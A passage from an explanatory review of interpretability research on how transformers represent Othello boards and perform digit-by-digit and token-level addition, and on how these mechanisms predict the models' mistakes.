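5. They used the rules of Othello to work out the legal moves on the edited board. If there were *N* of them, they compared them with the model's *N* highest-ranked moves. Every illegal move included and every legal move left out counted as an error.

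They did this for 1,000 edited boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it can't.

| Edited board | Errors per case if the predictions stay the same | Errors per case after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable by legal play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Unreachable by legal play | 2.59 | 0.06 |

Because the two lists have the same length, each wrong move displaces a right one and so counts as two errors. The model's moves therefore matched the edited board exactly in at least 94% of the reachable cases and 97% of the unreachable ones. These figures are slightly inflated because Li and colleagues tried several starting layers and highlighted the one that worked best.

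Boards that legal play cannot reach are the stronger test, because the model could not have memorized continuations from them during training. If the edit had only damaged the model, its moves should have become worse in no particular pattern. Instead, anyone who knew the edited board and the rules of Othello could have predicted the model's output. This is still a prediction about an altered network, because no sequence of legal moves would lead the intact model to such a board.

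### Mine and yours

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the linear probes had failed because they were trained to detect the wrong categories. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players and represents each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). A black disc is "mine" on black's turns and "yours" on white's, so a linear probe for "black" would have to read the same activations in opposite ways on alternate moves.

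With the new categories, a linear probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly at the best layer. With black and white as the categories, the best linear probe classified 75.0% correctly, and the best nonlinear probe 98.7%.

This made editing the board much simpler. Instead of searching step by step for activations that worked, Nanda and colleagues added a fixed direction to the activations at each layer, *x*′ = *x* + *αp*, where *p* is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on the chosen square and *α* sets the size of the change. Flipping a disc this way reduced the average number of errors per case from 2.72 to 0.10, about as well as the earlier method. The simpler edit is also better evidence, because a flexible nonlinear probe and a long search make it easier to find activations that just happen to work.

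The researchers also erased discs, which reduced the errors from 2.73 to 0.02. In a real game, a filled square never becomes empty again. If an erased square became playable, the correct output would include a move already on the move list, which the model had never encountered in training.

The linear code also helped explain how the model tracks empty squares. A square is empty if its token hasn't appeared, so attention heads in the first layer should write "not empty" when they copy information about earlier moves. Nanda and colleagues calculated from the weights what each head would write and compared it with the probe's "empty" direction. The average similarity was −0.862, where −1 means exactly opposite. Right after these heads, a probe distinguished empty squares from filled ones with 98.9% accuracy.

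Other researchers have found similar representations. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, repeated the linear edits with nearly perfect results. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe works even on a one-layer model. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of T5, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They report that they matched the models' representations to the board without supervision, with up to 99% accuracy, and that the models had learned very similar board features.

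### Why knowing the board doesn't predict mistakes

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) concludes from the linear edits that the board representation causally determines the model's outputs. The edits are good evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board and uses it. But to predict particular mistakes, a researcher would also need to know the rule the model uses to turn the board into moves.

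Suppose a hypothetical model detects every way of trapping discs except one, the long diagonal from A1 to H8 with all six squares in between held by the opponent. It would represent the board perfectly and use that representation on every move, but it would overlook A1 whenever only that diagonal made the move legal. A researcher who knew about the gap could name the positions where the model would fail, while someone who knew only that the model uses the board would expect it to get them right.

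Li and colleagues mapped which squares matter for a given move by editing each one and measuring how much the move's probability changed. In the model trained on random games, the important squares were almost always the ones that made the move legal. This finding is more specific than the claim that the model uses the board, but it doesn't show where the model departs from the rules.

The model may not use the same rule throughout a game. Nanda and colleagues expected it to compute the board state in earlier layers and the legal moves in later ones. From about move 30, however, the correct moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board state. When few squares are empty, most of them are legal, so a simpler method may suffice. Yet editing the model's representation of the board still worked late in the game, reducing the errors from 1.99 to 0.11. They suggest that the model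 has several circuits for choosing moves, or that it computes a rough answer first and then refines it using the board state.

### A collection of local rules

The 2024 research post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* looked for the missing rules inside the model and found many small ones, each covering a few squares. For example, when the opponent has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, one neuron pushes the model's representation of B4, C4 and D4 toward "yours". The neuron doesn't apply this rule elsewhere on the board. Language models seem to do arithmetic with a similar collection of rules, which a later section covers.

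This is right when the opponent's discs on B4 and C4 are trapped, but the neuron doesn't detect whether they are. In the last two rows of the following table, A4 is legal only because playing there traps discs in another direction.

| Row 4 before the opponent plays A4 | Correct result | What the neuron promotes |
|---|---|---|
| B4 mine, C4 mine, D4 yours | all three yours | all three yours |
| B4 mine, C4 mine, D4 empty | no change | all three yours, wrong on every square |
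| B4 yours, C4 mine, D4 mine | no change | all three yours, wrong on C4 and D4 |

The post reports that when this rule misfires, the model still computes the correct board state, but needs more layers to do so. A researcher can therefore use the neuron to predict a delay inside the network. Predicting a mistake in the output would also require knowing which other rules apply to the same squares and whether they are strong enough to correct the error.

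Other neurons connect the board to legal moves. A square is legal if at least one line from it contains a run of the opponent's discs followed by one of the player's own. The post counts 1,036 such patterns across the board. It uses the F1 score to measure how well neurons detect them. This score penalizes missed patterns and false alarms, and equals 1 for a perfect detector. In three of the later layers, neurons devoted to a single move detected 75.2% of the patterns with an F1 score above 0.99. With looser criteria, the figure rose to 90.6%.

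Ablating a single pattern neuron in the middle or later layers lowered the probability of the move it detects by only 1.5 percentage points on average. In the last layer, similar neurons suppress the move, and ablating them raised its probability by about 15 points. Perhaps the last-layer neurons even out the probabilities, since every legal move was equally likely in the training games.

The roughly 100 patterns without a good detector are an obvious place to look for errors. The post suggests that illegal moves may come from rare cases that the rules handle badly, but leaves this for later work. At an error rate of 0.01%, the nearly 3.8 million held-out games should contain around 20,000 illegal top choices, which would be plenty of data to test it.

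The post acknowledges that finding local rules doesn't rule out a more general algorithm. A commenter pointed out that a collection of rules may be close to the best this architecture can do. People update the board after every move, but a transformer computes the boards for all moves in parallel. By the layer where it has finished an earlier board, it has also finished the current one, so it can't build the current board from the earlier one. Another commenter suggested investigating whether the model was still in a stage like the one before grokking, in which case more training might replace the local rules with something simpler.

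*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) fits decision trees to the model's neurons. Each tree reaches its output through a series of yes-or-no questions about the board. These descriptions are easier to turn into predictions than a few hand-picked examples because they can cover many neurons at once.

### Different routes to the same board

If a model chooses moves based on the board position, it should treat two games alike once they reach the same position. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this on Li and colleagues' two models in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, without altering the models' activations. They checked whether the models allowed the same continuations after different sequences of moves led to the same board, and whether the models distinguished between different boards. They also tested the models with detours, replacing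 some of a model's own moves with other legal ones.

| Test | Trained on random games | Trained on championship games |
|---|---|---|
| Same board, same continuations | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Different boards: share of the model's distinctions that are correct | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| Different boards: share of real distinctions that the model makes | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Games that stay legal without detours | 1.00 | 1.00 |
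| Games that stay legal with 10% random detours | 0.97 | 0.05 |

The model trained on random games did well on every test, as the board account predicts. But any model that lists exactly the legal moves would pass, whatever its mechanism, so the result is only modest support for the account. It is still stronger evidence than a high rate of legal top choices, which a model can achieve without tracking the board. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a version of Connect Four that has 1,000 rows and continues until the grid is full. A program that ignores the board and picks one of the seven columns at random would make a legal move more than 99% of the time.

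The championship model's score of 0.00 on the first test may exaggerate the problem. A pair of games fails if the model gives any move in 30 sampled continuations a probability above 1% after one game and below 1% after the other. A model of expert play probably gives many legal but poor moves a probability close to 1%, so a small difference would be enough to make a pair fail.

Tests with detours avoid this difficulty because they measure only whether moves are legal. The model's ordinary error rate explains part of the result. If the model is wrong on 5.17% of moves and makes 54 of the 60 moves itself, about 6% of games should stay legal, close to the observed 5%. With detours on half the moves, the same calculation predicts about 20%, but only 1% stayed legal. The model apparently does worse as games move further from expert play.

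Vafa and colleagues found a similar problem in transformers trained on routes through Manhattan. A probe could read the current intersection from a model trained on shortest routes with 91% accuracy, but the model scored only 0.10 on treating two routes to the same place alike. For a model trained on random routes, the probe's accuracy was 99% and the score was 0.50. In both cases, the probe's accuracy would have been a poor guide to how the model handled a new route.

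### Learning new tasks from the board

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on Othello makes a model rely on the board when it learns another task. They trained five types of model on Othello, then repeatedly fine-tuned them on small datasets that assigned each board a random label of 0 or 1. A model that generalizes from the board should give the same label to any two games that reach the same position.

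Othello training barely changed how consistently the transformer treated identical boards alike. It scored 0.703 with the training and 0.708 without it, where 1 is perfect. Its score for giving different boards different labels fell from 0.843 to 0.624 with training. The other types of model became better at treating identical boards alike, but were still far from perfect.

The models tended to group boards that had the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a model to output the whole board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. They conclude that such models often recover only "enough of" the board to determine the legal moves.

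This is compatible with the high accuracy of Nanda and colleagues' probe. If a probe reads each of 64 squares with 99.6% accuracy and its errors are independent, it gets the entire board right only about 77% of the time. A model can also use a detailed board representation to choose moves without relying on it during fine-tuning, perhaps because the legal moves are easier to reuse. The models tested were also different from Othello-GPT, and possibly weaker. The paper gives the share of their top choices that were legal as about 90% in one place and nearly 100% in another.

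The result means that researchers can't assume a board representation will carry over to new tasks. If the model groups boards by their legal moves, it should tend to confuse two boards that allow the same moves, even if one has many more black discs. This is more specific than predicting that fine-tuning will go badly, and the models' labels were indeed more alike for such boards than for other pairs.

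### Attention as a warning of illegal moves

Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, looked for signs that a model is about to make an illegal move. They tested the championship-trained model on 1,000 games of random legal moves, which are very different from its training data. Its next move was legal 95% of the time on average, but only 88% after 15 moves.

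Their method tries to work out which earlier moves made later ones possible. For example, a player may be able to trap a disc only because an earlier move changed its color. For each attention head in the last layer, Rohekar and colleagues assume that

*D*⁻¹*A* = (*I* − *G*)⁻¹ = *I* + *G* + *G*² + …,

where *A* contains the attention from each move to earlier ones, *D* is the diagonal of *A*, *I* is the identity matrix and *G* contains the direct influence of each move on later ones. The powers of *G* add the indirect influences. Statistical tests then determine which moves are independent once others are taken into account, and the remaining links form a causal graph.

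They score how clearly the attention fits such a graph using the entropy, or spread, of the tests' *p*-values. The *p*-values should be spread out for independent moves and concentrated near zero for dependent ones, so the score is the entropy for independent moves minus the entropy for dependent moves. Legal moves became more common as the score rose. The average score was higher before legal moves than before illegal ones at every tested length between 10 and 30 moves, but the difference was statistically significant only from 15 to 22. Raw attention values gave a significant difference at only one length, so the causal analysis added information beyond the raw values.

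In a second experiment, Rohekar and colleagues found that the model kept more of its accuracy when they removed low-scoring attention heads first than when they removed high-scoring ones first. This suggests that heads with a clearer causal structure matter more for legal play.

The score might work as a warning of illegal moves, but it comes from the last attention layer, when the model has almost finished choosing its move. It also shows only that an error is more likely, not which illegal move the model will make. To be useful, the score should predict errors better than the probability the model gives its top move, which can be read without causal analysis. Rohekar and colleagues found the same relationship between the score and legal moves in a model trained on about 2.9 million chess games and tested on random games.

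## Missed carries in digit-by-digit addition

Researchers have proposed mechanisms for ordinary addition that let them predict which sums a model should get wrong. They couldn't predict Othello-GPT's errors just from knowing that it uses a board representation. In addition, a model that writes its answer from left to right must account for a carry before it writes the digits to the right, where the carry starts.

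The sums 4997 + 5 and 4992 + 5 illustrate the problem. The table shows each column's digit sum before carrying.

| Column | 4997 + 5 | 4992 + 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands | 4 | 4 |
| Hundreds | 9 | 9 |
| Tens | 9 | 9 |
| Units | 12 | 7 |
| Answer | 5002 | 4997 |

The two sums differ only in their units, but the units determine the first digit of the answer. In 4997 + 5, the units column carries 1 to the tens, the tens then add up to 10 and carry 1 to the hundreds, and the hundreds likewise carry 1 to the thousands. This is a *carry cascade*. A column whose digits add up to 9 passes on a carry only if it receives one. A model that uses only the thousands, hundreds and tens when it writes the first digit can't tell these two sums apart, so it can only guess which answer begins with 5.

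### A one-layer model with a limited reach

In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with three attention heads to add five-digit numbers. Training covered about 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible questions, so the model could not have memorized the answers. They found that the model computes each answer digit in a largely separate stream, one step before outputting it. When they ablated all the heads at one step, usually only one digit of the answer changed.

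In their account, the model calculates a middle digit, such as the thousands digit, as follows:

1. One head adds the two digits in the thousands column, ignoring carries.
2. Another head classifies the hundreds column as carrying (10 or more), possibly carrying (exactly 9) or not carrying (8 or less).
3. The remaining head checks whether the tens column carries.
4. The feed-forward layer combines the three results. There are 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations, and Quirke and Barez suggest that the layer has memorized the right digit for each one, although they did not test this.

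A carry can therefore pass through one column whose digits sum to 9, but not through two in a row. The model should get 45 + 55 right but fail on 445 + 555. For 4997 + 5, these steps give 4002, because the carry reaches the hundreds but not the thousands.

Quirke and Barez report low loss on sums like the first and high loss on cascades like the second, but they give no separate loss or accuracy for cascades. Their evidence is a training curve that is much more erratic for questions involving a 9 column. At the end of training, the average loss on such questions was below 0.001, lower than the 0.021 for questions with no carries. This average includes both easy cases and cascades, and they describe these figures as not very informative.

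It is also unclear whether the prediction came first. The paper's introduction says that the researchers predicted the failure from their analysis and confirmed it by experiment. But the paper reports the high loss while discussing training curves, before it explains how the trained model calculates its answers. The researchers already had a list of the steps that any correct method of addition requires, and cascades were the rarest and most complex of these. They could have suspected from this list that cascades were hard, without knowing that this model's limit was two columns of 9.

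In a follow-up paper, *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a one-layer model that reproduces the original result. It got 12,621 of a million questions wrong, or 1.26%. Neither paper compares this with the error rate that the mechanism implies. The mechanism fails when a column that carries has two columns immediately to its left whose digits each add up to 9, and this pattern can start in three places in a five-digit sum. Two random digits add up to at least 10 with probability 0.45 and to exactly 9 with probability 0.1, so the expected error rate is 3 × 0.45 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1.35%.

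This is a close match if the test questions were random, though an overall error rate doesn't show that the errors were on the cascades. The error rate also helps resolve a discrepancy between the papers. According to the follow-up, the one-layer model answers 555 + 446 with 0901. The correct answer is 1001, and the original mechanism would give 0001. An answer of 0901 implies that a carry can't pass through even one column whose digits sum to 9, but a model with that limit would get about 17% of random questions wrong.

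### Why more training examples didn't help

Cascades are rare as well as long, so a model might fail on them only because its training data contains too few. Quirke and Barez had already added extra cascades to their training data. Quirke and colleagues report that increasing the share of these questions made training faster but did not lower the final loss. Using four or five heads in a single layer didn't help either, even though an extra head could have checked one more column. Two layers with two heads each were also not enough, and the smallest model that did much better had three heads in each of its two layers. These results count against rarity as the explanation for the one-layer model's failures. However, training the larger models still relied on extra cascades, which were part of the 60% of the data devoted to difficult cases.

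Most of the two-layer models were almost perfect. Those that added numbers of between 5 and 13 digits got at most three questions wrong per million. From these models, the researchers derived a method that can handle a cascade of any length. It gives each column a value of 1 if it definitely carries, 0 if it definitely doesn't and U (uncertain) if its digits add up to 9. It then combines the values from left to right:

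combine(*X*, *Y*) = *Y* if *X* is U, and *X* otherwise.

For 4997 + 5, the hundreds, tens and units have the values U, U and 1. Combining the first two gives U, and combining that with 1 gives 1, so the thousands column receives a carry. For 4992 + 5, the units value is 0, so the thousands column doesn't receive a carry.

In four of the models, Quirke and colleagues replaced activations to change only the carry that decided an answer digit. Only that digit changed, and control replacements had no such effect. This supports the account of how carries reach the answer, but the evidence again comes from altered networks.

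Subtraction has the same structure, with borrowing in place of carrying. A column is uncertain when its two digits are equal, as in the hundreds and tens of 5003 − 4. The researchers copied a trained addition model into a larger network and trained it on both operations. In one such network, they inserted 48 components, counting each head or feed-forward layer separately at each token position. After training, 42 of them contributed to addition, 40 to subtractions with a positive answer and 29 to those with a negative answer. Many contributed to all three, and components that had handled carries now also handled borrows. Accuracy fell when the researchers kept resetting the copied weights to their original values during training, so the network had to adapt the addition circuit.

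Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, found a similar division of work in other small two-layer models. The first layer mostly adds the digits in each column, and the second determines where a carry is needed and applies it. Kruthoff also reports suggestive evidence of this in three 7-billion-parameter language models.

### One digit of lookahead in language models

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) proposed in *The Lookahead Limitation* that large language models look only one column ahead when adding, although depth alone shouldn't prevent them from handling a cascade, since they have dozens of layers. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B write one digit per token. While these models were producing the hundreds digit of a three-digit answer, a probe could read the tens digit from their activations much better than the units digit. Its accuracy on the units digit was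 below 24%, compared with about 10% for chance.

The proposed rule estimates the carry from *t*, the sum of the digits in the next column, and *m*, the largest carry that column could receive. It calculates *t*/10 and (*t* + *m*)/10, rounds both down, and picks one at random. When two numbers are added, *m* is 1, so the results differ only when *t* is 9. The rule should be right half the time in that case and always right otherwise.

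To test it, Baeumel and colleagues built five sets of 100 sums each. The table shows how often the models got the first digit right.

| Example | Tens column adds up to | Rule's accuracy | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 231 + 124, no carry | less than 9 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| 236 + 125, carry into the tens only | less than 9 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| 252 + 163, carry from the tens | more than 9 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
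| 246 + 155, cascade | 9 | 50% | 77% | 81% | 100% |
| 256 + 142, no carry | 9 | 50% | 71% | 86% | 100% |

The last row is the most informative. Mistral got 29% of these sums wrong, even though no column carries in a sum like 256 + 142. Such errors are expected if Mistral can't rule out a carry from the units. If only carries made addition hard, this set would have been as easy as the first.

The table also shows that the limit isn't strict. A model that ignored the units digit couldn't distinguish the last two sets, so its average accuracy across them would be about 50% whatever it guessed. Mistral averaged 74% and Gemma 84%, so both must use some information about the units. The rule correctly predicts which sums are hard but overestimates how often the models fail on them.

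Llama-3 avoids the problem because it writes up to three digits as a single token. If it also uses only one digit past the token it is writing, it should fail when a cascade crosses from one token to the next. In 111,382 + 111,634, the tens carry into the hundreds, which add up to 9 and pass the carry to the thousands, the last digit in the first token. Baeumel and colleagues report a sharp drop in accuracy on the thousands digit in such sums, but not in six-digit sums without carries or with a carry directly from the hundreds. The model handled cascades inside a token well, so the test distinguishes a one-digit lookahead from a general difficulty with cascades.

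Nobody counted how often each kind of sum appears in these models' training data, so rarity is harder to rule out as a cause of errors here than in the small models. But it is a poor explanation for the errors on 256 + 142, because the tens digits add up to 9 in about one in ten random sums, and more than half of those sums have no carry from the units.

The rule also predicts the rest of a wrong answer less well. After wrongly starting the answer to 246 + 155 with 3, a model that worked column by column would write 301. In a later version of their paper, Baeumel and colleagues report that models tend to write 391, which is closer to the correct 401. Near misses like this may reflect a separate estimate of the answer's size, which the next section covers. They also describe a circuit that supplies the carry from the next column, and report interventions that confirm its role.

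### Adding more than two numbers

Adding more numbers raises the largest possible carry, so more column sums leave the carry uncertain. For four numbers, the carry can be as large as 3, and the rule guesses when the next column adds up to 7, 8, 9, 17, 18, 19, 27, 28 or 29. Those are 9 of the 37 possible sums, which gives an accuracy of (28 + 9 × 0.5)/37, or 87.8%.

This calculation treats every column sum as equally common. With random digits, sums near the middle of the range are more common, so the rule's accuracy for *k* numbers, up to ten, is about 1 − (*k* − 1)/20. The table below compares both predictions with the measured accuracy on the first digit when the prompt contained one solved example.

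| Numbers added | Rule, as published | Rule, with random digits | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.4% | 95% | 97.5% | 98.1% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 90% | 93.8% | 96.5% |
| 4 | 87.8% | 85% | 81.4% | 90.7% |
| 5 | 82.6% | 80% | 70.8% | 83.9% |
| 6 | 77.3% | 75% | 68.9% | 77.9% |

Gemma's accuracy was within four percentage points of the published prediction. Mistral's closely matched the prediction for sums of two and three numbers, but was up to 12 points below it for sums of more numbers. Without the solved example, both models were less accurate, and Gemma got 85.1% of three-number sums right.

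The good match for Gemma is weaker evidence than it seems, because the predicted decline assumes that the model guesses at random. If four digits in the next column add up to 7, they produce a carry only when they receive a carry of 3. When that column is the tens, this requires the four units digits to add up to at least 30, which happens about 2% of the time. A model that looked only one column ahead but always chose the more likely carry would be right about 95% of the time for four numbers, and almost as often for six.

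The models also make mistakes unrelated to looking ahead. The units digit never depends on a carry, yet when adding four numbers, Mistral got it right only 65.7% of the time, less often than the first digit. Adding a longer list of digits is apparently hard in itself. Baeumel and colleagues acknowledge that models do worse than the rule predicts when adding eight or more numbers, and suspect that the models saw few such sums in training.

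The published version nevertheless says the rule sets an upper bound on performance regardless of tokenization and model size. The later tests included two sizes of Gemma-2. On sums of two numbers, the 2-billion-parameter model got 92.2% of first digits right without an example and 94.6% with one. The 9-billion-parameter model got 98.8% and 99.2%, above the supposed limit of 97.4%. With random digits, even the best possible guess based on one column of lookahead would be right only about 95.5% of the time.

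Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?*, found that a few attention heads in the middle layers control carrying, and that different heads handle carries of different lengths. This mechanism is also less rigid than a one-column limit, but the model they studied still struggled with long sums.

### Newer models and written steps

Larger models still make mistakes near the boundary between carrying and not carrying. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. All of them became much less accurate as the numbers grew longer, except a version of Gemini that could run code.

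A mistake counted as a *close carry error* if the first wrong digit was one too high and the column to its right added up to 9, or if it was one too low and that column added up to 10. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes were of this kind. Most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's came from misalignment, in which the model shifts one number relative to the other before adding. Misalignment seems to depend on how the model splits numbers into tokens. GPT-5 splits them into groups of three digits, and was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three.

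Close carry errors include more than the failures that the lookahead rule predicts. Bie and colleagues count any incoming carry in a column's sum, so a total of 10 can come from 9 plus a carry, where the rule leaves the outcome uncertain, or from digits such as 6 and 4, where it should give the correct result. They also found that these errors look like independent random failures, with roughly the same chance *p* at each close carry. A sum with *n* close carries would then be right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This is compatible with a model that guesses at each uncertain column, but also with one that can look far enough ahead and occasionally makes a mistake.

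*The Shape of Addition* (2026) found the same concentration of errors inside language models. When a model adds the digits in a column correctly but gets the carry wrong, its activations lie near the boundary between two consecutive digit values, whereas other mistakes are more scattered. But *Close enough?* (2026) found that multiplication errors in small recent models were not concentrated at carry boundaries, probably because the model has to produce and add several partial products.

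All the lookahead tests required an immediate answer. If a model first writes out the column sums from right to left, it has already written the carry by the time it reaches the leading digit, so the mechanism no longer predicts that cascades will fail. Quirke and colleagues cite MathGLM, a specialized 10-million-parameter model that works step by step and gets 100% on integer addition. The version of Gemini with code execution usually calculated the sum with a short program, and Bie and colleagues traced its remaining errors to cases where it didn't run the program or miscopied the result.

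## Near-miss answers in large language models' arithmetic

Many language models don't have to look ahead for carries on small sums, because they treat any number up to several hundred as a single token. To answer 36 + 59, such a model picks one token, 95, from all the numbers in its vocabulary, though it can still pick the wrong one. Researchers have proposed four accounts of how pretrained models choose the token. All four combine, in different ways, a rough estimate of the answer's size with more exact information about its last digit. If only one part fails, the wrong answer should be a particular kind of near miss.

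### Fast and slow waves

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, studied GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, after fine-tuning it to add numbers up to 260. It got 99.74% of 3,420 held-out sums right. The researchers converted each layer's contribution into logits for the numbers from 0 to 520. Some layers raised the logits of every number close to the right answer. Others raised the logits of every number that leaves the same remainder as the answer when divided by a number such as 2 or 10. For 15 + 93 = 108, one layer raised the logits of all the even numbers, and another raised those of numbers ending in 8.

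These contributions look like waves when plotted against the possible answers. A wave with a period of 10 has peaks at 98, 108 and 118, so it identifies the last digit but not the size of the answer. A wave with a period of 520 has one broad peak near 108. When the researchers kept only the wave with a period of 2, the model's answer was correctly odd or even 99.59% of the time. With only the period-520 wave, the model was exactly right less than 4% of the time, but its guesses clustered around the right answer.

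The strongest fast waves have periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. Ten is a multiple of each, so the fast waves give equal support to all numbers with the same last digit. Removing the slow waves should therefore leave the last digit correct and produce errors that are multiples of 10. Removing the fast waves should produce small errors. Zhou and colleagues filtered the waves out of the feed-forward layers and the attention layers separately.

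| Waves removed | Accuracy | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | |
| Slow waves from feed-forward layers | 35.9% | off by multiples of 10, such as 10, 50 or 100 |
| Fast waves from attention layers | 78.4% | off by less than 6 |
| Slow waves from attention layers | 99.1% | |
| Fast waves from feed-forward layers | 98.1% | |

If the filtering had only damaged the model generally, about one error in ten would have been a multiple of 10. The two error patterns are therefore good evidence that the waves have separate roles, although the patterns come from an altered network.

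An unaltered network gives similar evidence. Zhou and colleagues trained another copy of GPT-2-XL on addition alone, starting from random weights. It developed no fast waves and got 94.4% of the held-out sums right. All of its roughly 190 errors were within 2 of the right answer, as expected from a model that only estimates size. The researchers report the missing waves and the small errors together, so this is a match between mechanism and behavior rather than an advance prediction.

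### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe how three models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, represent the numbers they add. They propose that the numbers lie along a helix, like marks on a coiled spring. If each turn of the coil covers ten numbers, then 7, 17 and 27 sit directly above one another. The angle gives the last digit and the height gives the size. The full version combines a straight line with four circles, whose periods *T* are 2, 5, 10 and 100. It approximates the activations for a number *a* as

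*h*(*a*) = *C* · [*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*) for each *T*],

where the matrix *C* converts these nine values into the model's much longer list of activations.

To test the helix, the researchers ran GPT-J on one sum, then replaced the activations for its first number with the helix's version of a different number. This raised the logit of the new sum's answer by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for that number's real activations and 6.13 for a general-purpose compression to nine values. The helix still did better than the compression when they fitted it to 80% of the numbers and tested it on the other 20%, so it can predict how the model represents numbers left out of the fit.

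According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, GPT-J adds by rotation, much like the clock algorithm for modular addition:

1. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helix positions of *a* and *b* to the end of the prompt.
2. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 combine them into the helix position of *a* + *b*.
3. Later layers, mostly feed-forward ones, convert this position into logits.

The second step is the least certain. The researchers found the two inputs and their sum in the right places, but couldn't isolate the multiplication of sines and cosines that would turn the inputs into the sum. They also found weaker evidence that Llama-3.1-8B uses a helix for the sum, and they suspect it uses other methods too.

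A rotation rule predicts which wrong answers should have the highest logits. In the simplest version, a circle with period *T* adds cos(2π*d*/*T*) to the logit of an answer that is off by *d*. The following table weights the four circles equally and leaves out the straight line.

| Answer is off by | Periods 2, 5 and 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
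| 2 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| 5 | −1.00 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 20 | 3.00 | 0.31 | 3.31 |
| 100 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

An answer off by 10 is only 0.19 behind the right one, so a little noise can put it ahead. An answer off by 1 is far behind, although it is numerically much closer. Answers 100 apart tie, so the model needs the straight line or a slower wave to separate them. Kantamneni and Tegmark found neurons whose effect on the logits has a period of about 200, which could separate these answers.

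A straight line fitted GPT-J's representation of the numbers almost perfectly, with an *R*² of 0.997, but adding positions along the line alone gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums below 100. GPT-J got more than 80% of these right. A tiny error in position along the line is enough to move the answer to the next number, while a circle with a period of 10 tolerates larger errors because it only has to separate ten positions.

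### A collection of narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied some of the same models and concluded that they don't use a single algorithm. The researchers found that individual neurons respond to simple patterns in the numbers and raise the logits of answers that fit. For 226 − 68, one neuron in Llama-3-8B responds because the result is between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to remainders or to particular digits. One addition neuron raises the logits of 63, 163, 363 and 464, among others, when the answer has a 6 in the tens place. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

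In each of Llama-3-8B's later layers, about 200 neurons, or 1.5% of the layer, were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these neurons to at least one rule. When they ablated all the neurons for a given rule, accuracy on problems the rule covers fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and accuracy on other problems fell less. They could also use a problem's numbers to work out which rules should apply, and so pick out neurons whose removal would make the model fail. Removing the same number of neurons belonging to other rules did much less harm.

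The two descriptions are partly compatible. A neuron that responds to every answer ending in 8 has a pattern with a period of 10, and one that responds to answers between 150 and 180 acts partly like a slow wave. The descriptions differ mainly on whether a compact rule covers all sums. If the model follows a clean rotation rule, the margin should be the same for every sum, so the rule predicts which wrong answer is likely but not which sums will fail. If the model uses many separate rules, some sums should be better covered than others.

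Suppose a model relies mainly on two rules for 226 − 68, one favoring answers between 150 and 180 and one favoring answers ending in 8. Together, they give equal support to 158, 168 and 178. If the model's other rules are too weak to separate these candidates, it may answer 168 or 178, which are off by 10 and 20. If the last-digit rule fails, the answer could be anything from 150 to 180. To predict the error, a researcher would therefore have to add up the support that the rules give to each candidate, because knowing that the model uses a bag of heuristics isn't enough.

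Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama-3-8B got right with 50 it got wrong to test two explanations for its errors. One was that too few rules apply, but on average more rule neurons applied to the problems it got wrong. The other was that the rules push too weakly toward the right answer. The total push was lower on the problems it got wrong, but only slightly. This difference could still matter, because the model answers wrongly whenever another number gets more support. But the total for the right answer alone would probably be a poor predictor of which problems the model gets wrong.

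### Adding 36 and 59 along two paths

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the sum 36 + 59 through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a more readable substitute for the model by replacing its feed-forward neurons with 30 million *features*, most of which are inactive on any given input. They then traced how the active features influence one another and the answer. The model appears to use two parallel paths:

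1. On the rough path, a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60 activates a feature for sums near 92.
2. On the exact path, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5.
3. The model combines the two results to get 95.

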